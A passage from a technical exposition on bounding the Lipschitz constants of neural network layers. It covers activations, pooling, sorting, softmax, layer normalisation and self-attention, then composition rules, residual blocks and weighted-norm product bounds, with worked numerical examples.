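SiLU is not averaged for any α, because its Lipschitz constant is above 1. Combettes and Pesquet multiply it by 10/11, which brings the constant just below 1, and report a weight of about 0.546 for the scaled function. If the neurons in a layer have different weights, the layer is averaged with the largest of them. A single neuron that takes absolute values therefore gives the layer weight 1, even if all the others are ReLUs. Keeping a separate slope interval for each neuron preserves the tighter slope bounds on the others.

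The slope interval also contains information that α leaves out. The sigmoid and ReLU both have α = 1/2, although the sigmoid's slopes never exceed 1/4. When m is positive, as for leaky ReLU, the interval limits how much the activation can shrink the difference between two inputs. In ℓ2, a leaky ReLU with a = 0.1 keeps at least a tenth of the distance between any two inputs, whereas ReLU can map distant inputs to the same output.

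Some bounds for whole networks use α, and others use the slope interval directly, though not every method accepts every interval. According to *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, an earlier version of its method could not handle leaky ReLU, SiLU or ELU because it restricted the slope bounds.

In recurrent networks, the lower bound on the activation's slope can decide whether the network is stable. Consider a single neuron whose state x changes at the rate −x + φ(wx + u), where w is a weight and u a constant input. The difference between two trajectories changes at the rate (dw − 1) times itself, where d is the average slope of φ between its two current inputs. If d can be anything from 0 to 1, the difference shrinks whenever w is below 1, however negative w is. If d can also be as low as −1, guaranteeing this requires |w| < 1.

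When w = −5, any two trajectories approach each other at least as fast as e^(−t) with ReLU, but with the absolute value and u = 0, a positive state x grows at rate 4x. *Contracting Neural Networks* proves the corresponding result for networks of many neurons: its stability conditions for slopes in [0, 1] admit strictly more weight matrices than those for slopes in [−1, 1].

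## Pooling, softmax, normalisation and attention

Max pooling, sorting, softmax, layer normalisation and self-attention are common layers that are neither affine nor componentwise. Each of their outputs depends on several inputs, so they have no diagonal slope matrix and each layer needs a separate argument. Standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

### Max pooling

Max pooling replaces each window of an image with its largest value, separately in each channel. This value cannot change by more than the largest change among the window's pixels. Let x and y be two versions of a window with max x ≥ max y, and let pixel i be the largest in x. Since max y is at least yᵢ,

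max x − max y ≤ xᵢ − yᵢ.

If the windows of a max-pooling layer don't overlap, its Lipschitz constant is 1 in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. It is at most 1 because each pixel affects only one output, and at least 1 because brightening the largest pixel of a window brightens the output by the same amount.

When max-pooling windows overlap, one pixel can be the maximum of several windows, and a small change to it changes all their outputs equally. If m is the largest number of windows that share a pixel, the layer's Lipschitz constant is m in ℓ1 and √m in ℓ2, but still 1 in ℓ∞. For k × k windows with stride s on a large image, m = ⌈k/s⌉².

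Most networks use a stride equal to the window size, as Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024) note in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, instead uses 3 × 3 windows with stride 2. Up to four windows share a pixel, so the ℓ2 constant is 2. AlexNet's three such layers multiply its product bound by 8.

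Max pooling can also increase distances in a norm that mixes channels, because two channels can have their maxima at different pixels. In the norm with squared length x₁² + x₂² + 1.8x₁x₂, ReLU has Lipschitz constant 2.29 because it can turn a change of (1, −0.9) into (1, 0). Max pooling does the same when a pixel changes by (1, −0.9) and is the maximum of its window in the first channel only. Pauli and colleagues therefore allow only diagonal weightings of the channels at a max-pooling layer.

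### Sorting

The GroupSort activation splits the coordinates into groups and sorts each group in ascending order. With groups of two, as in Splittgerber's wine network, it is also called MaxMin.

**Sorting is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2.** Reordering a vector doesn't change its length, so

‖sort(x) − sort(y)‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2 sort(x)·sort(y).

The same formula without sorting gives ‖x − y‖², so we need only show that sort(x)·sort(y) ≥ x·y. We can reorder the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) so that x is ascending, which leaves x·y unchanged. If y is not ascending too, there are positions i < j with xᵢ ≤ xⱼ but yᵢ > yⱼ. Swapping these two entries of y changes the dot product by (xⱼ − xᵢ)(yᵢ − yⱼ), which is never negative. Repeating such swaps sorts y without lowering the dot product, which proves the inequality.

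For example, x = (3, 1) and y = (1, 2) are √5 apart, but their sorted versions, (1, 3) and (1, 2), are 1 apart. The constant is exactly 1, since sorting leaves vectors that are already in order unchanged. The result also holds in every other ℓp norm, because sorting is piecewise linear and its Jacobian on each piece is a permutation matrix, which preserves all these norms.

In a weighted norm, the coordinates of a group must have equal weights, because sorting can move a change from one coordinate to another. However, the norm may also depend on the sum of the group's coordinates. Pauli and colleagues use squared norms of the form λ(x₁² + … + xₙ²) + γ(x₁ + … + xₙ)² for each group. Sorting doesn't affect the sum, so the second term doesn't change, and the first term cannot grow.

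The norm whose square is x₁² + x₂² + 1.8x₁x₂ has this form, with λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Sorting a pair is therefore 1-Lipschitz in this norm, while ReLU more than doubles some distances. Rules about which norms make an activation 1-Lipschitz don't carry over between componentwise activations and sorting.

### Softmax

Softmax turns a vector of scores x into probabilities

pᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ).

Classifiers often end with it, and self-attention uses it to weight its inputs. To find its Jacobian, take logarithms: ln pᵢ = xᵢ − ln Σⱼ e^(xⱼ). The derivative of ln pᵢ with respect to xⱼ is 1 − pⱼ if i = j and −pⱼ otherwise. Multiplying by pᵢ gives the derivative of pᵢ itself, so the Jacobian is

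J = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

For any vector v,

vᵀJv = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ² − (Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ)².

This is the variance of a random number that equals vᵢ with probability pᵢ. A variance is never negative and J is symmetric, so the ℓ2 norm of J is the largest such variance over vectors v of length 1. The variance of numbers between a and b is at most (b − a)²/4. If a and b are the smallest and largest coordinates of v, then (b − a)² ≤ 2(a² + b²) ≤ 2, so the norm is at most 1/2.

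With two classes, softmax reaches this limit of 1/2 when each class has probability 1/2 and the scores change in the direction (1, −1). Raising one score by a small ε and lowering the other by ε changes each probability by about ε/2. With three or more classes, softmax only approaches the limit in ℓ2, because reaching it would require all but two classes to have probability zero, and softmax probabilities are always positive.

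Nair (2025) proves in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that the constant is 1/2 in every ℓp norm. The absolute values in row i of J add up to

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + pᵢ Σ_{j≠i} pⱼ = 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ 1/2.

J is symmetric, so the same bound holds for its column sums, and an interpolation inequality extends the bound from ℓ1 and ℓ∞ to the ℓp norms between them. In ℓ1 and ℓ∞, softmax attains the bound whenever one class has probability exactly 1/2, regardless of how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

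Many earlier papers used 1 as the Lipschitz constant of softmax, which is valid but twice as large as necessary. Nair also found a published value of 1/4, which is too small and could invalidate a certificate. Luo and colleagues confirm 1/2 in their survey. Multiplying the scores by λ before applying softmax changes the constant to λ/2.

Trained networks come close to this worst case. Nair perturbed the attention scores of two language models on questions about everyday physical tasks and measured ratios of up to 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B.

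Most inputs are far less sensitive, and we can tell from the probabilities how much less. If p₍₁₎ and p₍₂₎ are the two largest probabilities, Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) show in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* that the ℓ2 norm of J is at most

p₍₁₎(1 − p₍₁₎ + p₍₂₎).

For n equal probabilities, the new bound is 1/n, which is exact, whereas the row-sum bound is almost 2/n. On the attention weights of a large image classifier, the new bound was 3.5% too high on average and the row-sum bound 85%. Softmax is least sensitive when one class has nearly all the probability or when many classes share it evenly.

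### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation rescales each token, the vector that represents one word or image patch in a transformer. For a token x with d coordinates, mean μ and variance s², it computes

yᵢ = γᵢ(xᵢ − μ)/√(s² + ε) + βᵢ,

with learned γᵢ and βᵢ and a small stabiliser ε. Unlike in batch normalisation at test time, the mean and variance come from the token itself, so the map is nonlinear.

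First set every γᵢ to 1. Let P be the matrix that subtracts the mean, let c = Px be the centred token, and let σ = √(s² + ε). Differentiating c/σ gives the Jacobian

J = (1/σ)(P − ccᵀ/(dσ²)).

J acts differently on three kinds of input change:

- Adding the same number to every coordinate has no effect, because the layer subtracts the mean.
- A change along c gets multiplied by ε/σ³. This is tiny when s² is much larger than ε, since stretching a centred token hardly changes its normalised version.
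- A change perpendicular to both gets multiplied by 1/σ.

For tokens with at least three coordinates, the ℓ2 norm of J is therefore 1/σ. It is largest when all coordinates are equal, so that s² = 0. **The ℓ2 constant of layer normalisation is 1/√ε, or about 316 for ε = 10⁻⁵.** Without a stabiliser, no finite constant would exist. For general γ, *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) derives the bound max|γᵢ|/√ε.

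The sensitivity drops quickly as the input moves away from a constant vector. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) stresses that it depends on a token's spread (its standard deviation s), not on its length. The vector (100, 100, 100) has zero spread, so the Jacobian norm there is 316. At (99, 100, 101) the norm is only 1.22, the same as at the much shorter vector (−1, 0, 1). In a sequence, the token with the smallest spread determines the layer's sensitivity.

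If every token has spread at least r, the local constant is at most 1/√(r² + ε), which is below 1 for r = 1. The Jacobian alone doesn't prove this bound because the region is not convex. To prove it, we can replace the layer by the linear map Px/√(r² + ε) wherever the spread is below r. The new function is continuous, agrees with layer normalisation in the region, and has a Jacobian norm of at most 1/√(r² + ε) everywhere.

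RMSNorm, a simpler variant that many recent language models use, doesn't subtract the mean. It divides x by √(‖x‖²/d + ε), so its constant is also 1/√ε when every γᵢ = 1, but it is most sensitive at the zero vector. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) relies on ε to make both layers globally Lipschitz.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of layer normalisation is at most max|γᵢ|(d² − 2)/(d√ε), a bound they describe as loose. For d = 768, γᵢ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, this bound is about 243,000. Multiplying the ℓ2 constant by √d gives a tighter bound of about 8,800.

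### Why self-attention has no finite constant

Self-attention replaces each token in a sequence with a weighted average of all the tokens, multiplied by a matrix V. For N tokens x₁, …, x_N, output i is

V Σⱼ Pᵢⱼxⱼ, where the weights Pᵢⱼ are the softmax over j of the scores xᵢᵀAxⱼ.

The matrix A combines the learned query and key matrices with a scaling factor, usually 1/√k for queries of length k. The score is a dot product between two transformed tokens, which is why the mechanism is called dot-product attention. Transformers run several attention heads of this kind in parallel.

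Kim and colleagues prove that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm. They use the fact that softmax limits how fast the attention weights change with the scores, but not how fast the scores change with the tokens. The resulting change in the weights is then multiplied by the tokens.

Their argument already works for tokens that are single numbers, with A = V = 1. Take the three tokens 0, r and −r. The first token gives every token a score of 0, so its weights are 1/3 each and its output is 0. If we move this token slightly to t, the other two scores become tr and −tr, and the weights tilt towards r. The derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is the variance of the three tokens plus the token's own weight,

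2r²/3 + 1/3.

This is 67 for r = 10 and 6,667 for r = 100. Finite steps show the same growth. With r = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to 5.76. With r = 100, moving it by only 0.01 moves the output to 57.5. Since r can be arbitrarily large, no Lipschitz bound holds for all inputs. Kim and colleagues also show that adding biases to the queries and keys doesn't produce such a bound.

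### Bounding the inputs

The simplest remedy is to limit the size of the tokens, because a continuously differentiable function has a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded region. *On the Regularity of Attention* (Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes, 2021) estimates this constant for attention. According to *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025), all existing upper bounds for standard attention require bounded inputs.

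If every token has Euclidean length at most R, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, give the ℓ2 bound

√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(4N + 1) + N).

With ‖V‖ = ‖A‖ = R = 1, this bound is 38.8 for 100 tokens and 387 for 10,000, so it grows like √N. In text generators, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The factor 4N + 1 then becomes N + 1, and the bound for 100 tokens falls to 24.6.

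The constant can indeed grow with √N. If every position puts nearly all its weight on the same token, moving that token moves all N outputs by about the same amount, and the ℓ2 length of N equal changes is √N times the length of one. Castin and colleagues prove that when V is the identity, the constant is at least √(N − 1)/2 up to a sequence length that grows exponentially with R². For the language models GPT-2 and BERT, that length is far greater than any used in practice.

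They also give a bound that doesn't depend on N, ‖V‖(1 + 3‖A‖R²)e^(2‖A‖R²). When ‖V‖, ‖A‖ and R are all 1, this bound is 29.6, which is smaller than the √N bound once there are more than about 58 tokens. But when ‖A‖R² = 100, the exponential alone exceeds 10⁸⁶, so the √N bound is the useful one for tokens of realistic norm.

When Castin and colleagues fed BERT passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland*, the local sensitivity of its attention layers, measured by the Jacobian norm, grew roughly like the fourth root of the sequence length N. On inputs they constructed to be sensitive, it grew like √N. In the trained GPT-2, growth on real text could exceed √N, apparently because the norms of the token vectors varied with N.

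Transformers bound the inputs of attention by placing a normalisation layer before it. After normalisation with γᵢ = 1 and βᵢ = 0, a token with 768 coordinates has length at most √768 ≈ 27.7. For 100 such tokens and ‖A‖ = ‖V‖ = 1, the √N bound is about 26,600. To bound the two layers together, we must also multiply by the normalisation layer's Lipschitz constant. Castin and colleagues suggest treating RMSNorm as a projection onto the unit sphere and using the attention bound with R = 1, but this leaves out the projection's own constant. Without a stabiliser, if a token has length 0.01, the projection multiplies some changes to it by 100.

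Yudin and colleagues obtain a sharper bound at a given input by using the attention weights. If X is the matrix of all tokens, P the matrix of weights and Jᵢ the softmax Jacobian for row i of P, the Jacobian norm of attention is at most

‖V‖(‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ maxᵢ‖Jᵢ‖).

For the tokens 0, 10 and −10, this bound is 134, twice the true value of 67. An earlier bound by Hu and colleagues, which does not use the weights and contains the factor N(N + 1), is 4,800. Castin and colleagues' bound for all tokens of length at most 10 is 624.

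The bound of Yudin and colleagues can grow linearly with the number of tokens N, faster than √N, because ‖X‖² can grow with N. They nevertheless found it tighter than the √N bound on a large image classifier, where the softmax Jacobians were small. Their bound applies to a single input, but a certificate needs the largest value over a region, where the attention weights can change.

### Changing the attention scores

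Kim and colleagues' L2 attention replaces the dot-product score with the negative squared distance between the query of token i and the key of token j, divided by the usual scaling factor. Distant tokens then get exponentially small weights. With the tokens 0, 10 and −10, each token attends almost only to itself, and the large derivative disappears.

The queries and keys must use the same matrix, since otherwise L2 attention has no finite constant either. With a shared matrix, a token is at distance zero from itself, so its own score is 0. Suppose the other N − 1 tokens all have score −u. Their weights are e^(−u) relative to the token's own weight of 1, and the weighted mean of the squared distances is

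(N − 1)ue^(−u) / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−u)).

Moving the tokens further away increases u but reduces their weights. The largest possible value, c, solves ce^(c+1) = N − 1. It is about 2.6 for 100 tokens, 4.4 for 1,000 and 10.5 for a million. Kim and colleagues prove that the variance that made dot-product attention unbounded cannot exceed c here, for any arrangement of the tokens.

For fixed weight matrices, the bound grows like log N in ℓ∞ and like √N log N in ℓ2. A numerical search for sensitive inputs found growth of roughly log N in both norms, so the factor √N in the ℓ2 bound may be unnecessary, although the search may have missed the worst inputs. In tests on predicting text character by character, replacing dot products with distances barely reduced accuracy, and using the same matrix for queries and keys reduced it a little.

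Another remedy, cosine attention, keeps the dot product but divides each query and key by its length, so the scores stay within a fixed range. The values, which are the vectors that attention averages, must be normalised too, because they are multiplied by any change in the attention weights. Nair tightens an earlier ℓ2 bound for this design, but the new bound still grows like N²/√ε, where N is the number of tokens and ε stabilises the division. With 100 tokens, ε = 10⁻⁵ and all other factors equal to 1, it is about 3.3 million. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that the official code of LipsFormer, the model behind the earlier bound, sets ε to 0, which may rule out any finite bound.

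Newhouse and colleagues themselves use attention that divides the scores by the query length d instead of √d. They measure vectors by their root-mean-square (RMS) length. We can measure a change to a sequence by the largest change in any one token, so that N equal changes count no more than one. Suppose that all queries, keys and values have RMS lengths of at most q, k and v. A change of δ in the queries then moves each score by at most kδ, and moves the output by at most vkδ. In the same way, a change in the keys counts at most vq times, and a change in the values at most once. If we add up the three changes, the Lipschitz bound is

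max(1, v·max(q, k)),

whatever the sequence length. With q = k = v = 1, attention is 1-Lipschitz in this sense. Queries, keys and values all come from the same tokens, however, so with weight matrices of RMS norm 1 the bound with respect to the tokens is 3.

With queries and keys of unit length, attention cannot focus on one token among many. All scores lie between −1 and 1, so among 1,000 tokens no token can get more than 0.73% of the weight. Somewhat longer queries and keys raise this limit. If q and k are √10 ≈ 3.16, a score can reach 10, and one token can get over 95% of the weight even when the other 999 have score 0. With v = 1, the bound rises only from 1 to 3.16. The bound holds only while the queries, keys and values stay within these lengths, which depends on the layers before them.

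## Composing the constants of layers

A network applies its layers one after another, and each layer can stretch the change that the previous one passes on. Suppose f has Lipschitz bound L_f and g has Lipschitz bound L_g. Then for any two inputs x and y,

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ L_g‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L_g L_f‖x − y‖.

The first step applies g's bound to the points f(x) and f(y), and the second applies f's bound to x and y. Repeating the argument one layer at a time shows that **the product of the layers' constants is a Lipschitz bound for a chain of any length.** If every activation has constant 1, the product bound of a network with m affine layers is ‖W_m‖ ⋯ ‖W₁‖. Other activations multiply this bound by their own constants, such as 1/4 for each sigmoid layer.

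The length ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ appears in both steps, so the norm on the output of one layer must also be the norm on the input of the next. For example, the ReLU network with W₁ = (1, 1)ᵀ and W₂ = [1, 1] computes 2 max(0, x) and has constant 2. Its first layer has constant 1 if we measure the output in ℓ∞, and its second layer has constant 1 if we measure the input in ℓ1. The product of these constants is 1, which is too small. With ℓ∞ in both places the constants are 1 and 2, with ℓ1 they are 2 and 1, and with ℓ2 both are √2, so the product is 2 in each case.

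The rule also works for local bounds if g's bound holds on a region containing everything f can output. When x₁ is negative in Network A, the first layer and its ReLUs output (0, max(0, x₂)), so together they have constant 1. The second layer multiplies changes in its second coordinate by 3. The product is 3, which is the exact local constant in ℓ2.

Scaman and Virmaux trace the first bound of this kind for a neural network to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, who computed an operator norm for each layer of AlexNet in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In the same paper, a network with two hidden layers of 100 sigmoid units misclassified every handwritten digit in its training set after deliberately chosen changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel, but none after random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Random testing was therefore not enough, whereas a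 Lipschitz bound covers both kinds of change. The 2026 survey by Luo and colleagues still gives the product of spectral norms as the basic bound for networks of dense and convolutional layers.

### Sums, concatenation and residual blocks

Many networks split into branches and join them again. If two branches f and g read the same input and the network adds their outputs, the triangle inequality bounds the Lipschitz constant of the sum by L_f + L_g.

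If the network instead concatenates the outputs of f and g, an input change of length δ moves the two parts by at most L_f δ and L_g δ. The Lipschitz constant of the combined output is therefore at most the norm of the vector (L_f, L_g), which is L_f + L_g in ℓ1, √(L_f² + L_g²) in ℓ2 and the larger of the two in ℓ∞. For example, if a transformer concatenates twelve attention heads with the same ℓ2 constant, the result has at most √12 ≈ 3.46 times that constant.

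When branches depend on separate parts of the input, their sum can have a smaller bound. For f(x₁) + g(x₂), the bound is the larger of L_f and L_g in ℓ1, √(L_f² + L_g²) in ℓ2 and L_f + L_g in ℓ∞. In network A, the terms max(0, 3x₁) and 3 max(0, x₂) both have constant 3, so the bounds are 3, 3√2 and 6. These are the network's exact constants in the three norms.

Multiplying two branches needs more care, since the product of two unbounded signals has no finite Lipschitz constant. Suppose f and g have single outputs that never exceed c_f and c_g in absolute value. Writing

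f(x)g(x) − f(y)g(y) = (f(x) − f(y))g(x) + f(y)(g(x) − g(y))

gives the bound c_g L_f + c_f L_g. As *Implicit Deep Learning* points out, the gates in common recurrent networks such as the LSTM multiply signals that have just passed through a bounded activation. For sigmoid(x) · tanh(x), both factors stay below 1 in absolute value, so the bound is 1/4 + 1 = 1.25.

Scaman and Virmaux turn the chain and sum rules into an algorithm, AutoLip, for any function that a software library can differentiate automatically. The library records the computation as a graph of simple steps. AutoLip visits the steps in order. At each one, it takes the step's constant with respect to each of its inputs, multiplies it by the bound already found for that input, and adds the results. They demonstrate it on the function

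ln(1 + e^(x/2)) + |x/2 − ω sin x|, with ω ≥ 0.

The term x/2 has constant 1/2, and the softplus in the first part leaves this bound unchanged. In the second part, ω sin x has constant ω, so the difference has bound 1/2 + ω, which the absolute value leaves unchanged. Adding the bounds for the two parts gives 1 + ω. This bound is exact, because for large x the first part has slope close to 1/2 while the second repeatedly reaches slope 1/2 + ω.

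AutoLip's bound is a sum over all paths from the input to the output, where each path contributes the product of the Lipschitz constants of the operations along it. This sum ignores any cancellation between paths. For example, the two paths in x − x/2 contribute 1 and 1/2, so the bound is 1.5, while the function's Lipschitz constant is 0.5.

A residual block computes x + g(x), where g is the function computed by the block's layers. If g has Lipschitz constant L, the block's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 + L. No smaller bound holds for every such g, since g(x) = Lx attains this one. If the block instead takes a weighted mean of x and g(x), and L is at most 1, its Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

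Younger applies the rule in reverse, in a planner for a simulated robot. A learned model predicts the robot's next state as z + g(z, u), where z is the current state and u is the action. Limiting the Lipschitz constant of g to c − 1 makes the whole model c-Lipschitz. The planner applies the model up to 30 times in a row, so for fixed actions, the last predicted state is c³⁰-Lipschitz in the starting state. With c = 1.1, this bound would be about 17.4.

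### Growth with depth

The product bound grows or shrinks exponentially with depth unless the constants stay close to 1. For fifty layers, the product is about 10¹⁵ if each constant is 2, about 117 if each is 1.1, and about 0.005 if each is 0.9. In the last case, two inputs at distance 1 have outputs at most about 0.005 apart, so the network is very stable but its output barely depends on its input.

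*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) contains a version of the bound that depends only on the network's shape and its largest absolute weight, w. A matrix with I rows and J columns has a Frobenius norm of at most w√(IJ), so its spectral norm is at most that as well. In the product over all layers, each hidden width appears twice under a square root, once as a number of rows and once as a number of columns. For a network with d inputs, one output and hidden widths d₁, …, d_k, the bound is therefore

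w^(k+1) · √d · d₁d₂ ⋯ d_k.

With ten hidden layers, doubling w multiplies this bound by 2¹¹ = 2,048. The true constant of a ReLU network without biases grows by the same factor when every weight is doubled, because its output is multiplied by 2 for each affine layer.

The Lipschitz bound for a stack of residual blocks grows more slowly with depth if the branches have small Lipschitz constants. With n blocks whose branches each have constant 1/n, the bound is (1 + 1/n)ⁿ, which stays below e ≈ 2.718 for every n.

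Later layers can also amplify an error in one layer's output, by at most the product of their Lipschitz constants. An error of 0.01 followed by two layers with constant 2 can reach 0.04 at the output, while the same error in the last layer's output stays at 0.01. Maier, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Risk Estimator for Known Operator Learning*, use this bound to estimate how much training data a network needs. Their example network reconstructs X-ray scans with one learned layer followed by a fixed filter K, a fixed projection Aᵀ and a ReLU. They bound the expected squared error of the output by 8‖K‖²‖Aᵀ‖² times that of the learned layer. The factor 8 comes from applying (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b² three times. Only the learned layer contributes an error here, so the product rule gives the same bound without the 8.

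### When the product is exact

The product bound is exact only if a single change of the input is stretched as much as possible at every layer. Each affine layer must map the change it stretches most to one that the next affine layer stretches most, and the activation between them must transmit that change without shortening it.

In ℓ2, a layer stretches its leading right singular vector the most and maps it to the direction of its leading left singular vector. For the product of the layers' constants to be tight, the left vector of each layer therefore has to match the right vector of the next, up to sign. With ReLU, there must also be an input at which every hidden unit that takes part in the change is on. Scaman and Virmaux argue that these conditions are rarely met. An activation can only rescale coordinates, so it has limited ability to turn one layer's singular vector into the next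 layer's. If the weight matrices stretch all directions equally, the affine layers align automatically, and only the activations can make the product loose.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, every hidden unit that feeds the most sensitive output must instead change by the same maximal amount, with a sign that matches its weight. Units that don't feed that output can be off.

Neither Network A nor Network B meets these conditions in any of the three norms:

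| Network and norm | First layer | Second layer | Product | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ℓ1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| A, ℓ2 | 3 | 3.162 | 9.487 | 4.243 |
| A, ℓ∞ | 3 | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| B, ℓ1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B, ℓ2 | √2 | √2 | 2 | 1 |
| B, ℓ∞ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In Network A, the first layer triples x₁ and the second layer triples the other hidden unit. No signal passes through both weights of 3, but the product bound multiplies them. In ℓ2, for example, the first layer stretches (1, 0) most, to (3, 0), but the second layer stretches (1, 3) most and leaves the size of changes along (1, 0) unchanged.

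In Network B, the first layer turns a change of 1 into (1, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 1), the direction the second layer stretches most. Without its ReLUs, the network would compute x − x = 0. The ReLUs set one of the two coordinates to zero, so the change no longer cancels, and the constant rises from 0 to 1. Ignoring the activations and taking the norm of W₂W₁ is therefore not a valid way to bound the Lipschitz constant of a network whose weights have mixed signs.

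### Choosing weights for the hidden layers

The norms on the input and output depend on what we want to know, for example how much a small change to every pixel can affect a score. The norms on the hidden layers appear only in the middle of the proof, so we can choose them freely, as long as neighbouring layers use the same norm on the space they share and the activations keep their Lipschitz constants. Componentwise activations keep theirs in every weighted norm.

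If S is the diagonal matrix of hidden weights, the first layer's norm becomes ‖SW₁‖ and the second layer's becomes ‖W₂S⁻¹‖. For Network A, take the weights (1, 3), so that a change in the second hidden unit counts three times. Then

SW₁ = diag(3, 3) and W₂S⁻¹ = [1, 1].

The first matrix has norm 3 in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and the second has norms 1, √2 and 2. The products are 3, 3√2 and 6, so all three bounds are now exact.

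For ReLU, we could get the same result by multiplying the second row of W₁ by 3 and dividing the second column of W₂ by 3, which leaves the function unchanged because 3 max(0, x₂) = max(0, 3x₂). For tanh, this rescaling would change the function, since 3 tanh(x₂) levels off at 3 and tanh(3x₂) at 1. A weighted norm doesn't change the network, so it works for tanh too. With tanh in place of ReLU, Network A has gradient (3, 3) at the origin, and the weights (1, 3) again give its exact constants.

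The benefit of weighting the hidden norms can grow exponentially with depth. In a network of 50 layers that alternate between diag(2, 1/2) and diag(1/2, 2), with ReLUs in between, each layer has ordinary norm 2, so the product of the norms is about 10¹⁵. But the scalings in each pair of layers cancel, so the network computes max(0, x) in each coordinate. If we use the hidden weights (1/2, 2) after every odd-numbered layer and ordinary norms elsewhere, every layer has norm 1, so the product is also 1.

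### The absolute-value matrix bound

In ℓ∞, we can compute the best weights for any feedforward network in one pass. Let |W| be the matrix of absolute values of W and let **1** be the vector of ones. Define

r₀ = **1**, r₁ = |W₁|r₀, r₂ = |W₂|r₁, and so on.

If no input changes by more than 1, no unit in hidden layer i can change by more than its entry in rᵢ. We therefore define the length of a change in layer i as the largest ratio of the size of a unit's change to its entry in rᵢ. A unit whose entry is zero never changes, so we can leave it out. By the weighted row-sum formula, the norm of a hidden layer Wᵢ is the largest ratio of an entry of |Wᵢ|rᵢ₋₁ to the matching entry of rᵢ. These two vectors are equal, so the norm is 1.

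The last layer keeps the ordinary ℓ∞ norm on its output. Its norm is the largest entry of |W_m|r_{m−1} = |W_m| ⋯ |W₁|**1**, which is the largest row sum of the matrix |W_m| ⋯ |W₁|. All other factors are 1, so the whole product telescopes to

‖ |W_m| ⋯ |W₁| ‖∞.

For Network A, r₁ = (3, 1). Dividing by these entries is the same as using the weights (1/3, 1), which are proportional to (1, 3). The bound is 3 + 3 = 6.

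No other choice of weighted ℓ∞ norms in the hidden layers gives a smaller product of operator norms. These operator norms depend only on the absolute values of the weights, so replacing each Wᵢ by |Wᵢ| doesn't change their product. By the product rule for matrices, this product is at least the norm of |W_m| ⋯ |W₁|.

Giving each layer its own weights can lower the bound further. For four copies of the earlier matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), using η = (1, 4) in every layer lowered the bound only from 6,561 to 5,184. With separate weights, the vectors r₁ to r₄ are (3, 9), (9, 57), (27, 321) and (81, 1,713), and the bound is 1,713. If there are ReLUs between the copies, this is the exact constant, because when the network's inputs are positive, every ReLU receives positive values and leaves them unchanged.

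Pintore and Després derive the bound by expanding the matrix product into paths. Each entry of |W_m| ⋯ |W₁| corresponds to one input and one output, and is the sum of the absolute products of the weights along every path between them. They prove that in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ the bound never exceeds the ordinary product bound. In ℓ1, we compute the weights backwards from the output, using the transposed matrices. For Network A, this gives |W₂|ᵀ · 1 = (1, 3).

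The matrix also bounds each output separately. A 1-Lipschitz componentwise activation never enlarges any coordinate of a change, and a layer W turns a change v into one whose coordinates are at most those of |W||v|. Applying this layer by layer gives

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |W_m| ⋯ |W₁| |x − y|

in every coordinate. Taking norms on both sides shows that the norm of |W_m| ⋯ |W₁| is a Lipschitz bound whenever the input and output norms are absolute. Combettes and Pesquet prove a result of this type that includes ℓ2.

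In ℓ2, however, the absolute-value bound can be worse than the ordinary product bound. The matrix [[1, 1], [−1, 1]] has spectral norm √2, so the product bound for two copies in a row is 2. Replacing the entries with their absolute values and multiplying the two copies gives [[2, 2], [2, 2]], whose spectral norm is 4.

Weighted ℓ2 norms avoid this problem. Let p and q be the leading right and left singular vectors of |W_m| ⋯ |W₁|, and let σ be the spectral norm of this product. Multiplying p by the absolute weight matrices in order gives a vector a at each hidden layer, and multiplying q by their transposes in reverse order gives a vector b. If all entries of these vectors are positive, hidden unit i in each layer gets the weight √(bᵢ/aᵢ).

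To check these weights, let M be the weighted matrix of absolute values between two hidden layers. Let x be the vector with entries √(ab) in the earlier layer, and y the corresponding vector in the later one. Then Mx = y and Mᵀy = x, so MᵀMx = x. Since x is positive, 1 is the largest eigenvalue of MᵀM by the Perron–Frobenius theorem, and M has norm 1. The same calculation gives norm √σ for the first and last layers. The product of the norms is therefore σ for the matrices of absolute values, and at most σ for the weighted matrices with their original signs. For Network A, a is proportional to (3, 1) and b = (1, 3), which gives weights proportional to (1, 3). For the two copies of [[1, 1], [−1, 1]], the weights are equal and the product stays at 2.

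### What weights cannot repair

Network B has constant 1, but no choice of weights brings its bound below 2. The same holds for every absolute norm on the hidden layer. The first layer maps a change of 1 to (1, −1), so its norm is at least ‖(1, −1)‖, which equals ‖(1, 1)‖ in an absolute norm. The second layer maps (1, 1) to 2, so its norm is at least 2/‖(1, 1)‖, and the product of the two norms is therefore at least 2.

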